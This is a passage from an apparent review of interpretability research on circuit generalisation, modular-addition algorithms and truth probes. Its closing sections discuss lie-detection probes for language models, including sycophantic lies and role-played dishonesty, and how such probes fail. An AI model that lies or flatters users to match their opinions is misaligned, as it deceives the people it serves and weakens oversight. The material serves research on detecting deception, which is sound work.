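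Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its true computation was known. One connection carried information about token positions, which are the same in every prompt, so it belonged in the circuit under zero ablation but not under replacement from another prompt. Three automatic search methods seemed to make mistakes when judged against the zero-ablation circuit, but they made none when judged against the circuit for the kind of ablation they used.

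A test on new prompts must use the same ablation method on the source and target prompts. Otherwise a drop in the score might come from the change in method. The method also determines whether the test is of the claim that the circuit chooses between names or the claim that it produces the right name unaided.

### Measuring the shortfall

The 2024 studies judged the circuit mainly against the full network. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, added a comparison with the circuit that the same search method finds on the new prompts. Their procedure has six steps:

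1. Write several variants of the task that differ in one respect at a time. For indirect objects, they added a third person (complexity), changed the order of the names (syntax), or replaced names with labels such as "Person X" (subject matter).
2. Find a circuit on each variant, using the same method and the same circuit size. They used 600 prompts per variant. For each connection in the network, they estimated how much patching it would change the answer, averaged the estimates over the prompts, and kept the top 5% of connections.
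3. Run each circuit on 200 fresh prompts from its own variant and from the variants to be compared with it.
4. Calculate the *shortfall* for each transfer from a variant i to a variant j.
5. Estimate the noise floor for each variant.
6. Count the transfer as a failure only if the shortfall is greater than both variants' noise floors.

The shortfall is

Δ(i→j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

where f is faithfulness, Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the circuits from the two variants, and Dⱼ is the set of test prompts from variant j. Both scores come from the same prompts, so a variant on which every circuit scores poorly will not by itself look like a failure to transfer. In GPT-2 small, for instance, the circuit from prompts that mention the subject first scored 0.85 at home but only 0.55 on prompts that mention the indirect object first. This looks like a large drop. But the second variant's own circuit scored only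 0.59 there, so the shortfall was just 0.04, and the transfer counted as a success.

To estimate a noise floor, Rai and colleagues used *bootstrapping*, which simulates new test sets by drawing prompts from the existing one with replacement. They drew two such sets of 200 prompts, scored the variant's own circuit on both, and recorded the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the differences as the noise floor. The noise floors ranged from 0.013 to 0.219, with a median of 0.056. They excluded one pair because a variant's floor was about 1.22. The empty circuit scored almost as well as the full network on that variant, so the faithfulness formula divided by nearly zero.

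*Entity binding* provides the most striking example. A prompt says which object is in each of eight boxes, and the network has to recall the contents of one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the circuit from questions about the eighth box scored 0.93 on those questions. The circuit from questions about the first box scored 0.27 on them, so

Δ(1→8) = 0.93 − 0.27 = 0.66

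which is far above any of the noise floors. In the other direction there was no shortfall, because the eighth-box circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first box and that variant's own circuit scored 0.80. (The main text of the study gives 0.93 as the first-box circuit's score at home, but its full results give 0.80.)

### How often circuits transferred

Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks and compared 136 pairs across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They left out tasks that a model could not do reliably. In *sequence completion*, the task closest to ordinary induction, the network has to continue a repeated series of tokens.

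| Task | Both directions | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 32% of pairs transferred both ways, but 172 of the 272 individual transfers succeeded (63%). Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. All the sequence-completion circuits transferred. This gives some support to claims about induction, though these variants differed only in how much earlier text the network had to match.

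The 86 one-way results could mean that one circuit contains everything the other needs, or that two different mechanisms partly overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit found on three-person prompts scored 0.98 on two-person prompts, higher than the 0.90 scored by the circuit found on those prompts. The two-person circuit scored only 0.57 on three-person prompts, where the three-person circuit scored 0.98. In this case, someone who had studied only two-person prompts would have missed part of the mechanism.

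Rai and colleagues consider the seven pairs that failed both ways the best evidence of separate mechanisms within a task. Three come from replacing names with labels, which caused a two-way failure in every model. In GPT-2 small, the shortfalls were 0.27 and 0.13, against a noise floor of 0.04. One possible reason is that the labelled prompts end with the word "Person", which has already appeared before each letter, so ordinary induction could contribute more to the answer. Other cases are marginal, such as an entity-binding pair that counts as a two-way failure because of a shortfall of 0.059 against a floor of 0.053.

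A shortfall can also be real but too small to matter. No transfer between the addition variants had a shortfall of more than about 0.03, yet two counted as failures because the noise floors were so low. A simple count of failures groups these two with entity binding, where the shortfall was 0.66. Researchers should report the size of each shortfall and compare it with the tolerance they set in advance.

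The noise floor accounts for random variation in the choice of test prompts, but not in the choice of the 600 prompts used to find the circuit. When Rai and colleagues found circuits on separate halves of a single variant's prompts, the two circuits shared only 58% of their combined connections. Repeating the search on a second sample from each variant would show how much of a shortfall this variation explains.

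The test detects only scores that are too low. A circuit from entity-binding prompts with eight boxes scored 1.98 on prompts with two boxes, where the home circuit scored 1.11. This counts as a success because the shortfall is −0.87, even though the eight-box circuit matches the network much less closely. S2 hacking would pass for the same reason. A simple remedy is to compare each score's distance from 1, which is 0.98 for the eight-box circuit and 0.11 for the home circuit.

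### One faithful circuit, two mechanisms

A circuit can transfer perfectly and still not be a single mechanism. To show this, Rai and colleagues took pairs of different tasks and searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of prompts from both. In Llama-3.1-8B, the results for addition and entity binding were:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
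| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two specialised circuits are almost useless on each other's tasks, but the mixed circuit does well on both. It is mostly a combination of the other two. Of its connections, 28% appear in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

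When the prompts mix two tasks, the search averages each connection's importance over both. Suppose a connection has an importance of 0.8 for addition and 0 for entity binding. Its average over an equal mixture is 0.4, which may still be higher than the average for the great majority of connections, which matter to neither task. The search therefore keeps the important connections for both tasks. Measuring faithfulness can't reveal the mixture, because the circuit contains the connections used on each prompt and the unused ones may do little harm.

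High faithfulness therefore shows that a circuit contains enough of the network to handle the test prompts, but not that the same computation handles all of them. If indirect object identification included two kinds of problem, and the network solved each with a different mechanism, researchers could find one circuit containing both mechanisms, confirm it on thousands of new prompts of both kinds, and never notice that there were two.

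Mixtures do not always show this effect. Rai and colleagues found it in all ten combinations of task pair and model they tried with their main search method, but in only seven of nine with a cruder one. In one of the two exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so the search had in effect found a circuit for only one of the tasks. They also found the effect in GPT-2 small with a slower method that tests each connection directly, though they tried only one task pair.

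They propose sorting the prompts before searching for circuits, by grouping prompts that depend on similar connections and finding a circuit for each group. In the seven pairs that had failed both ways, this mostly separated the two variants without using their labels. The resulting circuits showed a clear division of labour in four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. In the other pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. Sorting is therefore useful for suggesting that a task contains several mechanisms, but a negative result is weak evidence that it contains only one.

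Rai and colleagues report that Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding, where earlier researchers had described one circuit, and that Franco and colleagues (2026) found several circuits for identifying indirect objects. Between 2024 and 2026, the question changed from whether a single indirect-object circuit works on new prompts to which prompts share a circuit.

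### Newer tools

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, July 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that makes some of these checks easier to run. It replaces the single faithfulness score with six checks. Two measure faithfulness with different kinds of ablation. The others test whether the circuit recurs on a new sample of prompts, survives changes such as paraphrasing, outperforms random circuits of the same size, and works on a related task.

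Results for indirect objects in GPT-2 small show why one number is not enough. One circuit scored a perfect 1.000 when signals from corrupted prompts were patched in, but 0.217 when everything outside the circuit was set to zero. Another scored 0.894 and 1.000 on the same two tests, yet none of its 15 most important components, 12 of which were MLPs, was among the 15 heads that Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified.

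CircuitKIT's check on related tasks can run a circuit from ordinary indirect-object prompts on DoubleIO prompts. It divides the circuit's score on the target by its score on the source, which is less informative than the shortfall. In the earlier name-order example, this ratio would be 0.55 / 0.85 ≈ 0.65, which looks like a serious failure even though the circuit did almost as well as the target's own circuit.

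The other tool is the *confidence sequence*, which *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses to account for early stopping. Researchers often check their results as they come in and stop when the score seems good enough. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that they fixed the number of prompts in advance, so stopping early can make a circuit look better than it is. A confidence sequence remains valid however often they check it.

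The more efficient version works like a series of bets. To test whether a circuit's true average score could be m, start with a stake of 1 and multiply it after each prompt:

K = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × (1 + λ₂(Y₂ − m)) × …

Each Y is the score on one prompt, between 0 and 1, and each λ is a bet chosen using the earlier results. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Researchers can therefore reject m if the stake reaches 20.

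With this method, Asiaee needed 102 samples to certify that a 13-head version of the indirect-object circuit recovers at least 90% of the network's behaviour, and 357 samples to certify 95%. A simpler method needed 1,875 samples for 90% and had not certified 95% after 2,000. The certificate applies only to the kinds of prompt and intervention the researcher declared, and it does not identify the mechanism. A version of the circuit with only three heads also passed the 90% threshold, after 110 samples.

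Researchers could use the same method to test shortfalls by running both circuits on the same prompts and tracking the difference between their scores, which often varies less than either score. They would need to replace Asiaee's score, which counts anything above 1 as 1 and would therefore treat S2 hacking as perfect recovery. They would also have to correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% across 272 transfers by limiting the chance for each transfer to about 0.02%.

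## Deciding whether two circuits that look different are the same unit

When researchers look for circuits on two sets of prompts, they often find different wiring. The network may have two units, one for each set, or a single unit that different wiring can implement, which philosophers call *multiple realisation*. A spring trap and a glue trap are both mousetraps, although they share hardly any parts. Findings about where to put one will probably apply to the other, but findings about the spring won't.

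If the two circuits are the same unit, functional claims should extend from one set of prompts to the other, even where structural claims fail. If they are separate units, we can't infer anything about one from a finding about the other. Wiring alone can't show whether there are one or two units, since even a tiny network can contain dozens of circuits that pass the usual tests.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

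Makou and colleagues kept the task the same and varied only how common the tokens were. Each prompt had five tokens, a target, ten unrelated tokens and then the first five again, and the network had to produce the target. All the tokens in a prompt came from one of four bands of frequency in the training data. A control condition drew on all four bands in proportion to frequency. Rare words tend to be longer, so the researchers matched word lengths across the bands.

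To find the circuits, they used an automatic method called ACDC. It goes through the network's connections, or *edges*, one at a time, replaces the signal on each with its value on a corrupted prompt, and discards the edge if the output barely changes. They ran it on three samples of prompts for each of the five conditions in five Pythia models, which gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits. They measured the overlap between two circuits as

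J(A, B) = number of edges in both circuits / number of edges in either circuit

In the largest model (1.4 billion parameters), J averaged 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models. Low-frequency circuits were also larger in every model except the smallest. In the largest model, circuits from the two lower bands scored 92.1% on prompts from the two higher bands, while circuits from the higher bands scored 71.7% on prompts from the lower bands. These differences do not necessarily mean that rare and common tokens have separate mechanisms.

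### What the extra edges do

If a band had its own mechanism, the edges peculiar to its circuit should help on that band's prompts and do little for the others. Makou and colleagues started from a *universal core*, the edges that appeared in the circuits for all five conditions. They then added one band's specific edges and measured how much the accuracy rose on each set of prompts:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the band's own prompts

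In the largest model these gains were 0.733 and 0.756, for a transfer efficiency of 0.97. The smallest model had the lowest efficiency, 0.81. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by no more than 0.03.

This test may be less direct than it sounds, because the edges Makou and colleagues added seem to have included everything in a band's circuit outside the core. They define band-specific edges as those found in only one condition, and they report elsewhere that such edges contribute almost nothing. But in every model, the gain they report on a band's own prompts matches the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. Some of the edges outside the core also occur in other bands' circuits, which would make the high transfer less surprising.

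Another result avoids this problem. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the universal core lacked. The universal core alone reached only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Redundancy would explain the difference. If two edges carry the same information and the network needs only one, ACDC can discard either but not both, and small differences between prompts can determine which one it discards. A useful edge will then be missing from some circuits.

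In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three searches on the same band, yet each circuit did about as well on the other searches' prompts as on its own. Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges found in most of them.

They also repeated the main tests on a subject-verb agreement task, in which the network had to choose "is" or "are". Transfer efficiency was again high, at 0.94 to 0.99. But low-frequency circuits were not consistently larger, so that part of the copying result did not project to this task.

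### Exchanging activations between bands

*Interchange interventions* test the network without relying on the circuits. Suppose one prompt uses common tokens and has the target "river", while another uses rare tokens and has the target "sonnet". Researchers copy the residual stream at the final position from the first run into the second. If the network then outputs "river", the activation works in its new setting. In the four larger models, this succeeded at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. Success rates for exchanges between bands were within 0.4 percentage points of those for exchanges within a band.

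The best results came from late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in one model. By then the network may already have retrieved the target, so the test is good evidence that the answers end up in the same form but weaker evidence about how the network finds them. Predictions also settled later for rare tokens (78–90% of the way through the layers) than for common ones (61–72%). A claim about which layer finishes the copying would therefore not project across bands, even if the same mechanism does the copying.

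### Could the tests have detected two mechanisms?

A failure to find separate mechanisms means little unless the tests can detect them when they exist. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the network had to copy a token from the prompt, and after another it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six networks, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised rule depended on MLPs.

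The same search and transfer tests detected the difference in all six. Edges from one rule's circuit gave no benefit on the other rule, with an average transfer efficiency of −0.06, and J fell from 0.79 within a rule to 0.21 between rules. This is a useful control, but the two rules rely on very different components, and a subtler difference in a pretrained model could be harder to detect.

The tests also had limited statistical power to detect small effects. They had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on a band's own prompts, depending on the model, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. They did detect an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points, but Makou and colleagues attribute it to their ablation method, because it shrank to at most 1.2 points when they set signals to zero and was not statistically significant when they replaced signals with averages.

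Neither result is conclusive. Setting signals to zero left the three largest models barely able to do the task. Replacing signals with averages gave a larger advantage in those models, about 5 to 7 points, but it was too variable to be significant. The edges could still make a small contribution specific to each band, though their benefit to all bands is much larger.

### Scoring by edge or by source node

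Scoring circuits too generously can hide differences in their wiring. *Edge-level* scoring keeps only the connections that the search selected. *Source-level* scoring keeps every outgoing connection from any component that has at least one selected. If a head sends information to ten later components and the circuit includes two of those connections, edge-level scoring keeps two and source-level scoring keeps all ten.

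In the largest model, the universal core had an accuracy of 0.12 when Makou and colleagues scored it by edge and about 0.97 when they scored it by source. The extra accuracy came from connections outside the core. Source-level scoring also treats two circuits as identical if they select different edges from the same components, so researchers can't use it to tell whether the difference in edges matters.

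Keeping extra connections doesn't always raise the score, as Miller and colleagues' results for the indirect-object circuit showed.

### The clock and the pizza

The copying circuits differ in their edges, but the same question arises about algorithms in networks trained on *modular addition*. In modular addition, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by some number p. On a clock face, p is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks with p = 59 and described two algorithms the networks might use.

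Both start by placing each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa). Here w = 2πk/p, and the whole number k, called the *frequency*, determines how far apart consecutive numbers are. The clock algorithm adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points, which requires no multiplication of one input by the other. The midpoint is

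cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

so it lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum. The network then has to double that angle. It can do this with absolute values, which an MLP computes easily, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The two algorithms give a candidate answer c these logits:

Clock: cos w(a + b − c)

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

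The second part of the pizza formula is the same as the clock's and is largest when c is the right answer. The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm fail when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the algorithm can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Networks avoid this failure by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

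Zhong and colleagues found that, in a network with fixed attention weights, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits from a single circle, and the clock formula explained 75%. In a network with ordinary attention, the right answer's logit depended much less on a − b, as the clock formula predicts. Networks between these two may have used both algorithms.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined two of these trained networks, one of each type. They grouped neurons by frequency and looked at the values entering each group. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as midpoints do. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

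They also trained networks that received the two numbers' representations side by side. These networks kept both circles, which together form a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the circles' coordinates turns the torus into the disc, so the two shapes are closely related. This is good evidence that the supposed clock and pizza networks share their first stage. The shared stage doesn't by itself explain why their logits depended on a − b to such different degrees. On Zhong and colleagues' scale, where 0 means the logit depends only on a − b, the networks scored 0.17 and 0.85.

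### Three accounts of an MLP

Researchers have also given successive accounts of what the MLP does in these networks. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues said that it multiplied sines and cosines, but they did not explain how. A later hypothesis was that it used the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

with short straight segments approximating the squares. Then Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, concluded that the MLP approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing one slice.

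In simplified form, a neuron with phase φ adds two waves, cos(wa − φ) and cos(wb − φ), and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It then changes the logit of each c in proportion to cos(wc − 2φ). If the neurons' phases are spread evenly around the circle, their total approximates

∫ ReLU(cos(wa − φ) + cos(wb − φ)) cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = (4/3) |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c)

which is the pizza formula times a constant. No neuron multiplies the two inputs together.

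"It multiplies" describes the result and "it approximates an integral" describes the procedure, so both can be true. The account based on squares is a rival to the integral account because they differ on what individual neurons contribute. Only the integral account predicts that the approximation will improve as the phases cover the circle more evenly.

Yip and colleagues also criticise describing an MLP by running it on every input. This is easy with p = 59, since there are only 59² = 3,481 pairs of numbers. But the resulting table is no shorter than the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and it gives no prediction for a network trained with p = 61.

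### One algorithm for all the variants

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that all these networks use versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

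Each frequency in a network narrows down the answer in a similar way. A neuron responds to answers that are close together on its circle, and McCracken and colleagues call such a group an *approximate coset*. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle may be far apart on another, so only the right answer does well on all of them. In their model, for addition modulo n, the logit of c is

h(c) = Σ cos(2πf(c − a − b)/n)

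summed over the frequencies f that the network has learned. Every term is 1 for the right answer, while the terms for a wrong answer partly cancel. The clock has exactly this form, and the pizza has the same waves with an extra factor on each.

McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with n. By their formula, when n = 59, five random frequencies are enough to give a 90% chance that the right answer beats every other by at least 10% of its own score. When n = 5,900, nine are enough. In their experiments, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically in supposed clocks and pizzas and in plain MLPs. In most settings, the researchers could also replace first-layer neurons with fitted waves without losing accuracy.

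The waves don't have to be smooth. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that three idealised networks, one built from cosines, one from square waves and one from a mixture, all almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons tends to infinity.

But the logarithmic claim doesn't hold for MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned representation of the inputs. These used about n/2 frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. Zhong and colleagues' networks would be another hard test, because only 34% of their accurate one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles. Others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves.

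### How abstract is too abstract?

The copying circuits and the addition networks suggest that two circuits count as the same unit only for claims that hold in both. The supposed clock and pizza networks may be one unit when we predict how many frequencies a network will learn, but two when we predict which pairs of numbers it will do worse on.

The danger is that researchers can always make a claim hold for both circuits by making it vaguer. A more abstract description projects further because it leaves out details that vary, and a description that is abstract enough projects trivially. The table shows this for modular addition.

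| Description | Where it holds | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| A table of the MLP's outputs for all 3,481 pairs | One trained network | Any different output |
| The pizza formula | Networks whose logits depend on a − b in the way it predicts | Equally high logits for the right answer on all pairs |
| A sum of waves with few frequencies | Many transformers and MLPs, for many values of n | A network that uses about n/2 frequencies |
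| "It adds modulo n" | Every accurate network | Only wrong answers |

The description "it adds modulo n" fits every network that performs the task. Researchers who choose accurate networks therefore know in advance that it will fit, so the fit is no evidence that the networks share a mechanism. A description is informative only if some network could perform the task without fitting it. The sum-of-waves description meets this condition because the MLPs that use n/2 frequencies don't fit it but are also accurate.

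A definition can rule out too little in less obvious ways. McCracken and colleagues allow an approximate coset to be any size, so when the frequency f and the modulus n have no common factor, even the set of all n answers counts as one. They also say that neurons in later layers respond to combinations of approximate cosets, but enough waves together can reproduce any pattern of activity. The evidence for their account therefore comes mainly from two narrower claims, that first-layer neurons closely follow single waves and that a few frequencies are enough.

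The usual two-head account of induction is a good middle level of description for copying. It specifies no particular edges, so it can remain true when the wiring changes. In Makou and colleagues' largest model, all 25 heads with the induction attention pattern were part of the universal core. The account is also informative, because it is false of the positive-control networks when they answer from the memorised table.

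Hu and colleagues sensibly advise revising the level of description as evidence comes in, but researchers who move up a level after every failure will eventually reach a description that cannot fail. To guard against this, they can test the new description on a fresh target and record which predictions they gave up. For example, someone who replaces the pizza formula with the sum of waves can no longer predict that a network will have trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

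## Testing features on unfamiliar data

Claims about directions tend to be broader than claims about circuits. A circuit is supposed to carry out one task, but researchers who call something a "truth direction" imply that it separates true statements from false ones on any topic and in any format or language.

To test such a claim, researchers train a probe on the source data, then freeze its weighting of the activations and the threshold at which it classifies a statement as true. They score the frozen probe on the target data and need to compare the result with two other scores. A simple baseline, such as a rule that uses only the wording, shows how well a method can do without the activations. A new probe trained on the target data shows how well a probe could have done there.

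Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on statements about how many cities in a list belong to a given country. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists, where a fresh probe reached 0.82. (Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.) The frozen probe therefore kept

(0.57 − 0.5) / (0.82 − 0.5) ≈ 22%

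of the achievable advantage over guessing. The activations contained the information, but mostly not along the frozen direction. For sums with three operations the situation was different. When the prompt asked whether the sum was correct, even a probe trained on such sums scored only 0.59. If a frozen probe fails there, that is little evidence against its direction, because there was hardly anything for a linear probe to find.

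The target data also has to differ from the source data in the right respect. In *Rift* (2026), deception probes trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) scored a perfect 1.0 on lies about the other two. But every lie came from the same role-play prompt, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. *Rift* acknowledges that a probe that only recognised the role-play prompt would also have scored 1.0.

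### Negated sentences and a grue-like problem

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, companies and chemical elements, and found that the probes also worked on subjects left out of the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for the model LLaMA 30b and got similar results. Probes trained on other subjects correctly classified 81–83% of statements about scientific facts. But on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of the same facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy rose to only 53–60%.

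The property a probe detects can differ from truth in ways other than negation. In a set of plain, uncontroversial statements, "is true" may pick out the same sentences as "is true and contains no negation", "is commonly believed" or "is true and easy to verify online". Training rewards a probe only for matching the labels, so it can't select for truth over these other properties. The probe may have learned "is the kind of sentence usually labelled true", which matches "is true" on every case examined so far, just as "grue" matches "green".

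Researchers can rule out some rivals to truth by testing the probe on sentences where the rival and truth give different labels, such as widely believed falsehoods, which would separate truth from common belief. They can't separate truth from "true and verifiable" this way, because they have to verify a sentence before they can label it as true. Yet people would most like to use a truth probe on statements that nobody has verified. Researchers could wait until some of these statements are verified or refuted but, as with grue, the remaining ones would pose the same problem.

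Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to do without labels. Their method trains a probe p on pairs made up of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, by minimising

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second pushes them towards 0 and 1. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this, the probe's accuracy was only 50–57%. In one layer, it gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, even though about half of each were true. The probe had learned to detect the negation despite an adjustment intended to hide it.

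A better adjustment might prevent this particular mistake, but coherence alone cannot single out truth. For any property P,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not-x or not-P) = 1

so a probe for "true and commonly believed" can be just as coherent as a probe for "true".

### Two truth directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, argued that the earlier probes had mixed two directions together. They model the activation for a statement as

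a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The other direction, t_P, reverses when the statement contains a negation.

This model can explain why accuracy fell below 50%. Among affirmative statements, truth shifts the activation along t_G + t_P, so that is roughly the direction a probe finds. Among negated ones, truth shifts it along t_G − t_P. The frozen probe's response to truth is then proportional to

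(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

which is negative whenever t_P is the longer of the two.

Bürger and colleagues isolated t_G by training on both kinds of statement. Their probe was 94% accurate on new topics and only slightly less accurate on German translations. It was also 94% accurate on 104 replies that Llama 3 8B gave in role-played situations, such as an estate agent answering a question about termites. Ordinary logistic regression did equally well on new topics but was only 79% accurate on these replies, so two probes that score equally on one kind of unfamiliar data may not score equally on another.

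Poulis and colleagues showed that this finding depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities ranked negated ones almost perfectly backwards, but probes in the middle layers ranked them well. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers t_G accounted for more than t_P. So the two-direction picture may describe one stage of processing. It does not fully explain the original failure, since Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in the last nine of LLaMA 30b's 60 layers. Those experiments used an older model and more complicated probes, either of which might be responsible.

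Truth directions pass one check that SAE labels failed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested four kinds of probe on statements about the classes of animals. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, and 1.0 on the trained model, so they had found something that the network learned in training. But a trained network may also represent which claims are common or appear in textbooks, so this check doesn't rule out the grue-like rivals.

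### From false statements to lies

Researchers want truth probes mainly to catch models that lie, meaning models that assert something their own behaviour elsewhere indicates is false. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five types of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) in Llama-3.3-70B. The probes scored above 0.95 on their own type and transferred well to the others, but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In *sycophantic* lies, the model changes its answer to match the user's opinion. In the other kind, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so true statements go against what the user expects and count as lies. On this second kind, a probe for literal truth should score near 0 and a probe for meeting expectations should score near 1, so a score close to 0.5 fits neither.

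When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the types, it did well on all of them. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single type doesn't find it. Their conclusion is weaker than the original claim because the new probe had been trained on every type it was tested on. They also raise the possibility that the direction combines several narrower ones. Similarly, a circuit found on mixed prompts can contain two mechanisms.

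They also found a way to predict which probes will transfer. The ordinary cosine similarity between two probe directions explained 56% of the variation in transfer scores. A version weighted by Σ, the covariance of the target activations, explained 98%:

cos_Σ(v, w) = vᵀΣw / √(vᵀΣv × wᵀΣw)

For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0. But if the activations have a variance of 100 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, the weighted cosine is 99/101, or 0.98. The two probes will rank nearly all cases the same way, because they differ only in a dimension that hardly varies. Researchers can calculate Σ without labels, so they can look for likely failures before labeling the new data.

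### What the probes were tracking

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as its normal assistant self. In the easier version, true answers followed the ordinary assistant prompt and false ones followed the character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the harder version, both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt.

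They also built datasets in which truth conflicts with another property. One contains a request for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, with a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. A probe that tracks instruction-following instead of truth will score the wrong answer higher. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against instructions |
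|---|---|---|---|
| True facts, after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to identical prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple true and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| New probe: simple statements, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

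The new probe's perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because von Klinski and colleagues chose its training data to separate truth from compliance. Its scores on the characters are better evidence, since it was not trained on any.

They suggest that confusion with compliance helps explain the failures under a shared prompt. It can't be the whole explanation, because the probes in the third and fourth rows did very badly on the bracket test but well under the shared prompt. In another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three conflict tests but scored 0.171 under the shared prompt, so there are probably other unidentified confounders.

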